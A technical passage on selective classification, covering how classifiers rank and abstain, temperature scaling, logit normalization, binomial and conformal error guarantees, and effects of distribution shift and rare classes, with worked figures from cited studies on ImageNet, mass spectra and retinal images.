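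### Testing the sources one at a time

Rabanser and Papernot varied the sources of the gap separately. On artificial data shaped like two crescents, more noise lowered the accuracy-coverage curve, and a classifier limited to a straight boundary had a larger gap than a small neural network. On CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and StanfordCars, a simple network with two convolutional layers had a larger gap than two much deeper networks, ResNet-18 and WideResNet-50. The curves were also lower on images that human labellers disagreed about.

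They then tested two sizes of Gemma 3, a language model from Google, on multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge (school science) and MMLU (many academic subjects). The confidence score was the largest softmax output for the first word-piece of the answer. The last column converts the excess AURC into normalized AURC, which allows for the difference in accuracy:

| Test | Parameters | Accuracy | Excess AURC | Normalized AURC (calculated) |
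|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 billion | 56.2% | 0.114 | 0.35 |
| ARC-Challenge | 12 billion | 68.9% | 0.091 | 0.35 |
| MMLU | 4 billion | 59.6% | 0.107 | 0.35 |
| MMLU | 12 billion | 74.5% | 0.082 | 0.37 |

A larger model reduces the gap, as Rabanser and Papernot conclude, but the normalized figures suggest that this is only because it makes fewer errors. It ranks its predictions no better than the smaller model does on ARC-Challenge, and slightly worse on MMLU. The same caution applies to the image networks, because their excess AURC also depends on accuracy.

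Noise had a larger effect. For the smaller model, the excess AURC was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of MMLU and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter. A random ranking never has an excess above about 0.37, so on the noisiest quarter the score did little better than chance. However, the split was based on how much people and language models agreed on the answers, so some of the "noisy" questions may have answers that are clear but hard to find. A stronger model could get those right.

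### Accurate probabilities, same ranking

Calibration and ranking are different properties. A network that is right on 90% of inputs and gives every prediction a confidence of 0.9 is perfectly calibrated, but its score is useless for choosing which inputs to refuse.

Temperature scaling is the most widely used way to calibrate a trained network. It divides all the raw scores by one number T, the temperature, before the softmax step:

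p_j = exp(z_j / T) / (exp(z_1 / T) + … + exp(z_K / T))

A temperature above 1 makes the outputs more even, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. Engineers usually choose the temperature that makes the true labels of held-out inputs most probable. Dividing every score by the same positive temperature can't change which score is largest, so the predicted label stays the same.

With two classes, the ranking of inputs also stays the same, because the confidence score depends only on the difference between the two raw scores, and the temperature scales every difference by the same factor. With three or more classes, some inputs can swap places. Rabanser and Papernot give the example of one input with raw scores of −2, −3 and −3, and another with 0, −0.1 and −3. At a temperature of 1, their confidence scores are 0.576 and 0.512, but at a temperature of 3 they are 0.411 and 0.428, so the second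 input now ranks first.

Such swaps made almost no difference on CIFAR-100. The table from *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* compares four methods, with results averaged over five runs. Calibration error is the average difference between confidence and accuracy after grouping predictions by confidence.

| Network | Measure | Softmax score | With temperature scaling | Self-adaptive training | Ensemble of five |
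|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network | Average gap | 0.086 | 0.085 | 0.081 | 0.065 |
| | Calibration error | 0.142 | 0.008 | 0.116 | 0.019 |
| ResNet-18 | Average gap | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.028 | 0.026 |
| | Calibration error | 0.052 | 0.045 | 0.034 | 0.026 |
| WideResNet-50 | Average gap | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.028 | 0.026 |
| | Calibration error | 0.066 | 0.050 | 0.046 | 0.030 |

Temperature scaling cut the simple network's calibration error by about 94% but its gap by only about 1%. The numbers of correct, misclassified and unassured outputs at any given coverage would therefore hardly change. If the engineer keeps the threshold at, say, 0.9, these numbers can change because the scores shift, but moving the threshold on the old scores would have had almost the same effect.

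The ensemble had the smallest gap on all three networks, although its calibration was worse than temperature scaling's on the simple network. Averaging several networks usually also improves accuracy, so the smaller gap may not come entirely from better ranking. The Pap smear study by Albzour and Lam is a clearer case, because the ensemble's advantage there came from better ranking even though its calibration was worse.

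Some calibration methods damage the ranking. Histogram binning replaces all the scores in a range with one value, so the classifier can only choose at random among the inputs in that range. Vector scaling adjusts each class separately, which can reorder inputs for better or worse. The thesis recommends forms of both for improving the ranking. Rabanser and Papernot's later paper advises against them, citing a 2024 study by Le-Coz, Herbin and Adjed in which both methods consistently lowered failure-detection AUROC.

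A perfect ranking, by contrast, makes good calibration easy. In *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration*, Zhou and colleagues construct confidences by assigning 1 to predictions above the threshold that separates correct from incorrect ones, and 1/K to the rest, where K is the number of classes. With ten classes and 90% accuracy, the incorrect 10% of predictions have a confidence of 0.1, so the average calibration error is only 0.01.

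### Changes that reorder the inputs

Changing the temperature can reorder many inputs by confidence when there are many classes, because two inputs swap places whenever their scores tie at a temperature between the old value and the new one. Rabanser and Papernot understate this effect when they argue that only a vanishingly small share of inputs can be reordered because two scores are equal only at isolated temperatures.

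Suppose a network with 1,000 classes gives one photograph a probability of 0.50 for "cat" and spreads the rest evenly over the other 999 classes. It gives another photograph 0.55 for "cat" and 0.45 for "dog". The softmax score ranks the second photograph higher, although no other class comes close to "cat" in the first. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reverses the order by changing the scores to 0.999 for the first photograph and 0.60 for the second.

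Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, found networks where this matters. They tested 84 trained classifiers on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, using 5,000 images to tune each score and 45,000 to evaluate it. The table gives the normalized AURC of two of these networks (lower is better):

| Confidence score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 0.440 | 0.184 |
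| Temperature tuned for accurate probabilities | 0.351 | 0.185 |
| Temperature tuned for low AURC | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Largest raw score after logit normalization | 0.169 | 0.202 |

Tuning a single temperature more than halved the figure for EfficientNet-V2-XL but did not reduce it for VGG16. The improvement also depended on what the temperature was tuned for, since the temperature that gave the most accurate probabilities achieved only about a third of the possible improvement.

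Logit normalization, the last method in the table, scales each input separately. ("Logits" is another name for the raw scores.) It subtracts the average raw score μ from each score and divides the result by the overall size of the scores:

z'_j = (z_j − μ) / (|z_1 − μ|^p + … + |z_K − μ|^p)^(1/p)

The largest z' is the confidence score. If one input has raw scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 and another has double those scores, the softmax score is 0.66 for the first and 0.86 for the second. Logit normalization with p = 2 gives both 0.72. A larger p gives more weight to the most extreme scores and less to the small scores of the many unlikely classes. The engineer picks p by trying several values on held-out images, and fewer than 500 ImageNet images were enough for a nearly optimal choice.

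Before tuning, EfficientNet-V2-XL had a selective risk of at least 5% at every coverage. Logit normalization lowered this to 2% at a coverage of 55.3%, without retraining the network. Per 1,000 images, that is about 542 correct, 11 misclassified and 447 unassured outputs. Tuning brought clear gains for 58 of the 84 networks. For the other 26, including VGG16, the plain softmax score was about as good as any alternative, and Cattelan and Silva recommend keeping it in such cases.

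These gains did not come from better calibration, since logit normalization had little effect on calibration and sometimes made it worse. The networks that improved most were underconfident. Cattelan and Silva suspect that the cause is training techniques that soften the labels, such as label smoothing and mixup. Label smoothing trains the network to give the true class slightly less than the full probability and spread the rest over the other classes, while mixup trains it on blends of two images and their labels. The researchers had not yet confirmed that either technique was a cause.

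Rescaling the final scores can't recover information they have lost. The extra network that Rabanser and Papernot trained to predict errors avoids this limit because it uses the main network's internal features. It improved on the softmax score on both CIFAR-100 and StanfordCars, but added little to an ensemble on either dataset.

### Why higher accuracy doesn't guarantee a better ranking

Accuracy depends on which class has the highest score for each input, while ranking depends on how scores compare between inputs. Suppose a new version of the 1,000-input network corrects 50 of the 60 errors that the network already withheld at the low threshold, and every confidence score stays the same. Accuracy rises from 90% to 95%, but the failure-detection AUROC falls from 0.91 to 0.81, because a larger share of the remaining errors have high confidence scores. At the middle threshold, the network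 still has 740 correct, 10 misclassified and 250 unassured outputs, so a hospital that uses this threshold gains nothing unless it lowers the threshold.

*What Can We Learn From the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) compared 523 ImageNet classifiers and made it widely known that they differ greatly in how well their confidence ranks correct predictions above errors. One vision transformer was 99% accurate on the 47% of images it was most confident about, and 95% accurate at 80% coverage. EfficientNet-V2-XL was among the most accurate networks of its time, but it could not reach either accuracy at any coverage. The result suggested that designers might have to choose between an accurate network and one that ranks its errors well.

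Cattelan and Silva largely removed that choice by tuning the confidence scores of their 84 networks. After tuning, the order by AURC was almost the same as the order by accuracy. AURC depends directly on accuracy, so some of this agreement is built in, but the more accurate networks also tended to have better normalized AURC. The Gemma results show that this tendency doesn't always hold, at least for untuned softmax scores. A designer choosing between two networks should therefore tune both confidence scores on held-out data before comparing the networks, because the one that looks worse may only need a different confidence formula.

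## Setting a threshold with an error guarantee

If a threshold is kept because it produced few errors on test data, its low error rate may be partly luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, set a threshold for a CIFAR-100 network using about 5,000 held-out images. The network labelled about 1,005 of them and got 12 wrong, a selective risk of 1.2%. At the same threshold on about 5,000 new images, it labelled 1,067 and got 20 wrong, a selective risk of 1.9%.

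A sample can by chance be easier than the population it comes from. Searching for a threshold makes this worse, because an engineer who tries many thresholds and keeps the one with the widest coverage within a target error rate tends to pick one where the sample happened to contain few errors. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, measured this effect on simulated scores, using 200 labelled examples to choose the threshold and a target error rate of 5% on accepted inputs. The error rate on new data exceeded the target in 49% of trials when 10% of all inputs were misclassified, and in 73% when 30% were.

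### How much an error count can establish

Suppose a classifier gets a share b of its labels wrong in the long run. The chance that n labels contain no errors is (1 − b)^n, which is just under 5% for b = 1% and n = 299. An evaluator who finds no errors in 299 labels can therefore claim an error rate below 1% at 95% confidence, because a classifier with a rate of 1% or more would pass this test less than 5% of the time. In general, the claim requires

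n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − b)

labels without an error, where δ is the accepted risk of a false claim, here 0.05. Claiming a rate below 0.1% takes 2,995 labels. Refused inputs don't count towards these totals, so at 50% coverage the evaluator needs about twice as many test inputs, roughly 600 or 6,000.

If the n labels contain M errors, the evaluator adds up the chances of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to M errors, and finds the error rate b at which the total is δ:

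Σ (n choose j) × b^j × (1 − b)^(n − j) = δ, summed over j from 0 to M

The solution is an upper confidence bound on the selective risk. In the 1,000-input example, the high threshold gave 2 errors in 500 labels, an observed risk of 0.4%. The upper bound is 1.25%, because a classifier with that true risk would make two or fewer errors in 5% of such samples.

| Threshold | Errors / labels | Observed selective risk | 95% bound, one threshold tried | 95% bound, three tried |
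|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 / 900 | 4.44% | 5.75% | 6.14% |
| Middle | 10 / 750 | 1.33% | 2.25% | 2.54% |
| High | 2 / 500 | 0.40% | 1.25% | 1.54% |

The last column accounts for trying several thresholds. Without this correction, each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one of three is too low could be as high as 15%. Dividing δ by three keeps that chance to at most 5%, so the engineer can pick any of the three thresholds.

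At the low threshold, the observed risk is within the 5% limit, but the bound on the risk is above 5%. An engineer who wants a guarantee therefore has to use the middle threshold, which gives 120 fewer correct outputs per 1,000 inputs.

### Geifman and El-Yaniv's search

Geifman and El-Yaniv apply the same reasoning to every threshold that a held-out sample allows:

1. Run the trained network on m labelled inputs that played no part in its training, and rank the predictions by confidence.
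2. Set the threshold at the middle of the ranking, and count the labels and errors above it.
3. Compute the binomial bound, with δ divided by the number of steps in the search. That number is log₂ m, rounded up.
4. If the bound is below the target, move the threshold down to label more inputs. Otherwise move it up. Each move halves the remaining range.
5. When the steps run out, keep the widest coverage whose bound met the target.

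The search takes only 10 steps for 1,000 inputs and 15 for 25,000, so the correction is small. The algorithm as printed returns the last threshold it tries, along with its bound. That attempt may have failed, so the engineer needs to check the bound before using the threshold.

The held-out labels determine which thresholds the search visits. Correcting for 15 steps is enough if the true selective risk keeps rising with coverage, but the risk may not do so if the ranking is poor. Zhou and Wang instead divide δ by the number of all candidate thresholds, which is safer but loosens each bound.

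The best-known result from the 2017 paper is for ImageNet, where a prediction counted as correct if the true class was among the network's five highest outputs. With a target error rate of 2% and a stated confidence of 99.9%, a ResNet-50 network labelled 59.35% of about 25,000 new images and got 1.89% of those wrong. When only the top class counted, coverage at the same target fell to 25.85%. Later networks do much better on the top class alone. For example, the vision transformer reached 99% accuracy at 47% coverage, though without a guarantee.

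The stated 99.9% confidence does not match the paper's formula. The chosen threshold gave about 269 errors among 14,845 held-out labels. With δ = 0.001 and 15 steps, the formula gives a bound of about 2.3%, but the paper prints 2.0%. A network with a true error rate of 2% would make 269 or fewer errors in about 5% of samples of this size. The printed bounds for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are too low in the same way. A 2% guarantee at 99.9% confidence would have required a stricter threshold, with coverage between 59% and the 38% listed for a 1% target.

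The choice of formula for the bound matters most when labelled data are scarce. Hoeffding's inequality, a common shortcut, is valid but looser than the binomial tail. Zhou and Wang calculate that, with 200 labelled examples, 90% confidence and a 5% target, the binomial bound can certify a threshold if the 149 most confident predictions contain no errors, whereas Hoeffding's inequality would need about 1,520 error-free predictions. With only 200 examples, Hoeffding's inequality therefore can't certify even a perfect classifier.

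### Conformal prediction and sets of labels

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of a single one. It measures how unusual the input would look with each possible label, compared with a calibration sample, and leaves out the labels that make the input look too unusual. The set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − ε, where the user chooses ε. This guarantee requires the calibration data and the new inputs to be exchangeable, meaning every order of them is equally likely, as with random draws from one population.

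A designer can turn such sets into an abstaining classifier by returning a label only when the set contains exactly one. The error rate of those labels is not ε. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, show that with two classes it is

(ε − share of empty sets) / share of single-label sets

A set with both labels always contains the true label and an empty set never does, so all errors not due to empty sets come from single-label sets. If ε is 5%, no sets are empty and 20% have one label, then 25% of the single-label sets are wrong. An engineer can estimate this rate on new data by counting set sizes, without knowing any true labels. But with a fixed calibration sample, the overall error rate may differ somewhat from ε, so a strict guarantee requires a second confidence parameter, like δ above.

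*Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2022) reports this problem in a search for HIV drugs, where only 3% of the candidate molecules were active. Jin and Candès selected the molecules whose prediction set contained only "active". About 80% of the selected molecules were inactive with 90% sets, and more than 35% were inactive even with 99% sets.

### Conformal selection

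Jin and Candès propose a method that controls the error rate among selected inputs directly. To use it for abstention, the engineer treats "the classifier's label is right" as the property to look for. With the type of score they recommend, and ignoring ties, the method works on a batch of m new inputs as follows:

1. For each new input, count the errors in the calibration sample that had higher confidence. Add one and divide by the calibration sample size plus one. The result is the input's p-value.
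2. Sort the new inputs by p-value, and find the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most q × k / m, where q is the target error rate.
3. Label those k inputs and refuse the rest.

The p-value times m estimates how many wrong labels the batch would contain if the classifier labelled every input with a confidence score at least as high as this one's. Dividing by k gives an estimate of selective risk, which the rule keeps at or below q.

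Suppose the 1,000-input example is the calibration sample, and 900 of 1,000 new inputs score above the low threshold. An input at that threshold has a p-value of 41 / 1,001 = 0.041. With a 5% target, the p-value limit is 0.05 × 900 / 1,000 = 0.045, so the method labels at least 900 inputs. The binomial bound stopped at the middle threshold, which labelled 750 inputs.

Conformal selection can label more inputs because its guarantee is weaker. It limits the share of wrong labels only on average over calibration samples and batches, so the error rate with a particular calibration sample may be higher. A batch with no labels counts as having no errors, so a method that abstained on every input in nine batches out of ten and got half its labels wrong in the tenth would meet a 5% target.

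Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, extend the approach to errors of different sizes and distinguish two guarantees. The first limits the average error per returned label, and the second limits the average error per input, including refused inputs. For right-or-wrong labels, the average error per input is the expected generalized risk. Limiting it to 1% allows ten expected errors per 1,000 inputs whether the classifier labels 900 of them or 20, so half of those 20 labels could be wrong. Standard conformal risk control provides the second type of guarantee. According to *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026), the error rate among selected inputs is harder to certify because its denominator, the number of selected inputs, is also random.

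| Method | What stays within the limit | Over which randomness |
|---|---|---|
| Binomial bound with a search | Selective risk on future inputs | In at least a share 1 − δ of possible held-out samples |
| Conformal selection | Share of returned labels that are wrong | On average over calibration samples and batches |
| Conformal risk control | Wrong labels as a share of all inputs | On average over calibration samples and new inputs |
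| Conformal label sets | Share of sets that miss the true label | On average over calibration samples and new inputs |

The first guarantee is more useful to a hospital that calibrates one system and runs it for years, because the hospital gets only one calibration sample. A laboratory that screens many batches, with fresh calibration data for each, can rely more on a guarantee that holds on average.

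### Identifying molecules from mass spectra

A tandem mass spectrometer breaks molecules into fragments and records their masses as a spectrum. In *When should we trust the annotation?*, Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026) trained networks to identify a molecule from its spectrum by ranking up to 256 candidates from chemical databases. Their most accurate system, an ensemble of five transformers, ranked the right molecule first for 17.4% of spectra, in the top five for 35.6% and in the top 20 for 57.0%.

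They then applied Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm at 99.9% confidence. Half of the 17,556 test spectra served to set the threshold and the other half to check it. The table shows the coverage under three definitions of a correct prediction:

| Target error rate | Right molecule ranked first | In the top 5 | In the top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 7.7% | 15.5% |
| 20% | 5.1% | 15.0% | 42.5% |
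| 30% | 8.7% | 28.1% | 64.9% |
| 50% | 18.3% | 55.8% | 99.97% |

The measured error rate on the second half stayed below the target in every case. At a 50% target with the strictest definition, the 8,778 spectra produced about 839 correct, 763 misclassified and 7,176 unassured outputs. Roughly 690 of the unassured outputs were correct predictions that were withheld.

Jürgens and colleagues attribute the low coverage to the task, since any valid method must refuse most inputs when most predictions are wrong. This explains much, but not all, of the result. With 17.4% of predictions correct, a system with perfect ranking could label 19.4% of spectra at a 10% error rate, while the real system could label none. The rest of the shortfall comes from imperfect ranking and the strictness of the bound. At this confidence level, even an error-free run must contain at least 91 spectra to certify a 10%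 target.

In the top-20 results, the measured error rate at the 10% target was only 6.7%, because the bound requires a safety margin. Without this margin, a threshold with a measured error rate of 10% would label about 25% of spectra instead of 15.5%, based on interpolation between the results for the 10% and 15% targets. With a perfect ranking, 63% would be labeled, so poor ranking reduces coverage far more here than the guarantee does.

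### An average over familiar data

The binomial bound applies to the error rate averaged over all labelled inputs, so some kinds of input can have a much higher error rate. Zhou and Wang set a threshold for a detector of AI-generated images so that at most 20% of the images it accepted as real would be fake. At that threshold, the rate was at most 2% for fakes from two image generators and 23% to 30% for those from two others.

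*Selective prediction-set models with coverage guarantees* (Feng, Sondhi and colleagues, 2019) raises the same concern about label sets and suggests checking subsets that the evaluator defines in advance. Each subset then needs its own data. To claim with 95% confidence that the error rate in a patient group is below 1%, an evaluator needs at least 299 error-free labels from that group. With ten groups, the evaluator needs at least that many from each, and more to keep 95% confidence in all ten claims together.

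The guarantees also assume that new inputs resemble the calibration data. Zhou and Wang found that on inputs from unfamiliar sources, certified thresholds missed their targets far more often than the guarantee allows. In the mass-spectra study, the candidate list always contained the right molecule, which a chemist can't count on with an unknown sample. The test spectra came from only 2,998 molecules, and predictions for spectra of the same molecule may tend to be right or wrong together. If so, the binomial formula, which treats them as independent, gives too low an error bound for new molecules.

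Changes to the system can invalidate a guarantee even if the inputs stay the same. An engineer who retrains the network has to recalibrate the threshold. If the engineer tries five confidence scores on the same held-out data and keeps the best, they have to divide δ by five as well as by the number of search steps.

A certified threshold can also meet its error target by rejecting nearly every input. Zhou and Wang tested detectors of machine faults that barely separate faulty from normal sounds, and for error targets up to 20%, every certified threshold rejected almost all inputs. In their simulation with errors on 10% of inputs, the binomial bound gave an average coverage of 0.8% at a 5% target, while the uncertified threshold labelled 84.7% of inputs but exceeded the target error rate in about half the trials. More calibration data would recover much of the lost coverage in the simulation,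 where the scores rank inputs fairly well, but would do little for the machine-sound detectors, because even their most confident labels are often wrong.

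## Unfamiliar inputs, rare classes and groups of people

A selective risk of 1.3% is an average over one mix of inputs, and a certified bound on it covers only future inputs from the same mix. The average can stay low while the classifier does badly on a rare disease or on one group of patients. The 1.3% figure may also no longer hold once the inputs change.

### When the inputs change

A fixed threshold keeps neither coverage nor selective risk fixed. Suppose a hospital runs the network from the 1,000-input example at its middle threshold, and one of three things then happens to its images:

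| Situation | Correct | Misclassified | Unassured | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As tested | 740 | 10 | 250 | 75% | 1.3% |
| Blurrier images, scores as reliable as before | 492 | 8 | 500 | 50% | 1.6% |
| Same scores, but labels three times as likely to be wrong | 720 | 30 | 250 | 75% | 4.0% |
| 200 extra images from no known class | 740 | 50 | 410 | 66% | 6.3% |

The hospital can monitor coverage without knowing the true labels, and a sudden drop is a useful warning. But coverage fell most with the blurry images, which did the least harm, and didn't change when the errors tripled. Someone has to find the true labels for a sample of recent images to detect that increase. Restoring an error guarantee also requires a new calibration sample.

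The 200 extra images belong to none of the classes the network learned. They might, for example, show a different body part. The network can only misclassify these images or abstain, and abstaining never withholds a correct prediction, so an ideal score would put all 200 below the threshold. But such images can still get a high softmax score, as the teapot did with the dog-breed network. In the table, 40 of the 200 pass the threshold and account for 40 of the 50 wrong labels.

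### ShiftGuard

One way to detect unfamiliar inputs is to compare their representations inside the network with those of the training data, in addition to checking the network's output. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) aimed to use such a score to guard a classifier against changed data, but the published experiments include no changed data. The code has a module for corrupting images, but Gogulapati did not run it and makes no claim about detecting shifts. The experiments test whether the extra score helps to find misclassified images among unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs.

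Gogulapati trained a ResNet-18 network to 92.92% accuracy and compared the softmax score, the entropy of the outputs, and the distance between an input's internal features and the average features of its predicted class. Two more scores combined these signals with logistic regression. The thresholds came from 1,000 separate images and a binomial bound, corrected for 315 candidate rules. With a 5% limit on selective risk, the 10,000 test images divided as follows:

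| Score | Correct | Misclassified | Unassured | Errors in the 5,000 most trusted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 8,305 | 175 | 1,520 | 8 |
| Entropy | 8,308 | 174 | 1,518 | 8 |
| Distance | 6,094 | 102 | 3,804 | 48 |
| All three combined | 7,883 | 178 | 1,939 | 34 |

Adding the distance to the other two scores made the ranking worse. The most trusted half of the labels contained four times as many errors, and about 420 fewer correct outputs passed the certified threshold. With only 250 calibration images, neither score that used the distance produced a threshold certified at the 5% limit, while softmax and entropy still labelled about 71% of the test images.

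These results come from one training run and a simple version of the distance. They also provide little evidence about inputs that belong to none of the network's classes. A score can be poor for detecting a cat that the network mistook for a dog and still be good for detecting a photograph of neither.

### Counting every accepted outsider as an error

A classifier can combine two scores if one is better at finding misclassified inputs from known classes and the other is better at finding inputs from outside those classes. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) give each score its own threshold and return a label only when the input passes both. They test on both kinds of input, and count every accepted input from outside the known classes as an error.

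Their first measure, DS-F1 (DS stands for "double scoring"), combines the share of accepted labels that are right with the share of known-class inputs that get a right label. With A for correct outputs, S for all accepted inputs and N for the number of known-class inputs, it equals

DS-F1 = the largest value of 2A / (S + N) over all pairs of thresholds

The second measure, DS-AURC, extends the usual area under the risk-coverage curve. Coverage here is the share of known-class inputs that the classifier accepts. Many pairs of thresholds can give the same coverage, so DS-AURC uses the pair with the lowest selective risk at each coverage level, then averages those risks.

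DS-F1 penalises wrong labels only lightly. With the 200 outsiders in the hospital example, the value of 2A / (S + N) at the middle threshold is 1,480 / 1,790, or 0.83. If the network refused nothing, the value would be 1,800 / 2,200, or 0.82, although the number of wrong labels would rise from 50 to 300. Accepting one more input raises the value whenever the probability that its label is right exceeds half the current value, which is about 41% when the value is 0.83. The best setting by DS-F1 can therefore include labels that are more likely wrong than right, which makes it unsuitable for a hospital that is worried about wrong labels.

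Li and colleagues tested many second scores alongside softmax. The table gives DS-AURC, where lower is better. "Near" unfamiliar inputs resemble the known classes, such as CIFAR-10 photographs for a network trained on CIFAR-100, while "far" ones look very different, such as handwritten digits. MDS measures distance to class averages in the network's internal features, and Gram checks correlations among those features.

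| Scores | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax only | 0.202 | 0.368 | 0.241 | 0.098 |
| Softmax and MDS | 0.202 | 0.355 | 0.226 | 0.077 |
| Softmax and Gram | 0.201 | 0.313 | 0.241 | 0.097 |

A second score helped most with far outsiders and much less with near ones, which are harder to tell from the known classes. The best second score also depended on the task. Gram was the better second score on CIFAR-100 but barely helped on ImageNet. On its own, Gram was far worse than softmax, with an ordinary AURC of 0.549 on the CIFAR-100 test with far outsiders.

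Some of the improvement comes from how the two measures are defined. Both are calculated with the thresholds that work best on the test data, so adding a score can never make them worse. An engineer has to choose thresholds beforehand, using whatever unfamiliar inputs are available. Li and colleagues tested this once, setting thresholds with CIFAR-10 images as the unfamiliar inputs and then testing with handwritten digits. Two scores together reached an F1 of 26.0%, against 24.4% for softmax alone and 24.9% for the other score. The best thresholds for the digits would have given 31.9%. Adding the second score therefore raised F1 by about one point over the better single score, while using thresholds set on different inputs lowered it by almost six. The best softmax threshold was 0.927 for the CIFAR-10 images and 0.371 for the digits.

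Better training also helps. SURE+, Li and colleagues' training recipe, uses blended and distorted images and averages the network's weights over time. It lowered DS-AURC on CIFAR-100 from 0.368 to 0.314 when tested with far out-of-distribution images and only the softmax score. Adding a second score based on the nearest training examples lowered DS-AURC further, to 0.253. Part of the gain comes from higher accuracy on the known classes, which rose from 77.3% to 81.7%.

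All of these figures depend on how many outsiders the evaluator adds. If the hospital received 2,000 of them instead of 200 and the network still accepted a fifth, the selective risk would be 36% instead of 6.3%. Hospitals that expect different numbers of outsiders therefore need separate estimates, even if they use the same network and thresholds.

### How a rare class disappears into the average

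Overall figures can mislead even when nothing about the inputs changes. Take 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have a rare disease. Two refusal rules for the same classifier give these made-up results:

| Rule | Common class: correct / misclassified / unassured | Rare class: correct / misclassified / unassured | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 920 / 30 / 0 | 30 / 20 / 0 | 100% | 5.0% |
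| Rule A | 895 / 5 / 50 | 12 / 15 / 23 | 92.7% | 2.2% |
| Rule B | 905 / 15 / 30 | 6 / 2 / 42 | 92.8% | 1.8% |

Both rules cut selective risk by more than half while refusing only about 7% of patients. But under rule A, 15 of the 20 remaining errors fall on the rare class, and selective risk for that class rises from 40% to 56%. Rule B makes only two errors on the rare class because it refuses 42 of the 50 patients in it. That may be safe if a doctor sees all 42 promptly, but if nobody does, rule B finds only 6 of the rare cases, compared with 30 for the classifier without refusals.

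A network trained on few examples of a class tends to give that class low probabilities. Its correct predictions of the class therefore have low scores and are among the first that a threshold rejects, while a rare case misclassified as a common class can still have a high score.

Classes with equal numbers of examples can still have different error rates. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, yet Gogulapati's network recognised 97.1% of the cars and only 83.7% of the cats. Cats made up 10% of the images but 23% of the errors the network made before it was allowed to abstain.

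### The critical false-negative rate

Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, measured this problem on photographs of the retina. Their network sorts diabetic eye disease into four grades, of which the upper two need treatment. The test set had 7,948 images, 1,777 of them in these critical grades. The critical false-negative rate is

critical cases labelled as safe / critical cases that get any label

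Confusing the two critical grades doesn't count, because the patient would get treatment either way. Refused patients don't count in either number.

With no refusals, the network classified about 37% of the critical cases as safe. Refusing the 20% of images with the lowest softmax scores raised accuracy on the rest from 79.4% to 84.6%. This was the highest accuracy among the ten refusal scores compared, but softmax also had the highest critical false-negative rate, at 43.9%.

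Toure and Stephens wanted a score that responds to doubt about the critical grades in particular. They run a network with randomly varying weights 30 times on each image and look at how the probability of each class changes between runs. Raw variance underrates rare classes, because a class with an average probability of 0.01 can't have a variance above about 0.01, however much the runs disagree. They therefore divide by the average:

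C_k = (variance of class k's probability) / (2 × its average)

If the probability typically varies by 0.06 between runs, C_k is 0.03 for a class with an average probability of 0.06 but only 0.0036 for one with an average of 0.5. The network abstains on an image if C_k is high for either critical grade.

The published rates allow a rough count of what happened to the 1,777 critical cases at 80% coverage:

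| Refusal score | Accuracy on labelled images | Critical false-negative rate | Labelled safe | Labelled critical | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 79.4% | 37% | 655 | 1,122 | 0 |
| Entropy | 84.2% | 40.1% | 413 | 616 | 748 |
| Disagreement over all grades | 83.8% | 33.9% | 401 | 782 | 594 |
| Disagreement over critical grades (C_k) | 82.7% | 30.2% | 390 | 903 | 484 |

Entropy-based abstention withheld 242 dangerous errors, but also 506 critical labels that would have sent the patient to treatment. The rate went up because the misses fell by about a third while the useful labels fell by almost half.

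The critical false-negative rate of C_k is 10 points lower than that of entropy, but C_k leaves only about 23 fewer patients with a false "safe" label. Most of its advantage comes from correctly identifying more critical cases and sending fewer to the specialist. That saves a great deal of work, but if every refused patient gets a reliable examination, the two rules are almost equally safe. The critical false-negative rate should therefore be reported with the number of refused critical cases, just as selective risk should be reported with coverage.

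### Winning on area, losing at the threshold

Toure and Stephens also average the critical false-negative rate over all coverages. On their main network, C_k has the best average, 0.285, and softmax has 0.639. Since the rate without refusals is 0.37, refusing by softmax raised the rate among labelled critical cases over much of the coverage range.

When the 30 runs come from Monte Carlo dropout, the averages and the rates at 80% coverage rank the scores differently. CBEC has the best average in that case. It is high when probability moves back and forth between a safe grade and a critical one.

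| Refusal score, with dropout | Average over all coverages | Rate at 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| CBEC | 0.197 | 31.6% |
| Entropy | 0.249 | 29.4% |
| C_k for the critical grades | 0.419 | 39.0% |

CBEC has the better average because it does better when the network abstains on many images. A clinic that can review only 20% of its cases doesn't benefit from that, and would do at least as well with entropy. The difference between the two rates at 80% coverage is small enough to be due to chance, but the clinic still has no reason to prefer CBEC.

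The score C_k fell from first place to fifth with dropout, which estimates the network's uncertainty about rare grades less reliably. Designers therefore have to compare these scores on the network they will deploy.

C_k targets the dangerous class, but at 80% coverage it leaves about 120 more errors in total than softmax does, and it requires 30 runs per image. It can also miss unfamiliar patients. Toure and Stephens trained another network to predict deaths among adults in intensive care and tested whether its uncertainty could distinguish adults from newborns. Uncertainty about both outcomes together gave an AUROC of 0.815, but uncertainty about death alone gave only 0.740, because the newborns mainly affected the network's estimate of survival.

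A simpler remedy is a stricter threshold for the label "healthy", because missed cases receive that label. In the earlier disease test with two thresholds, lowering the "healthy" threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 made the classifier abstain on 20 cases it would have missed, but also on 80 healthy people.

### Groups of people

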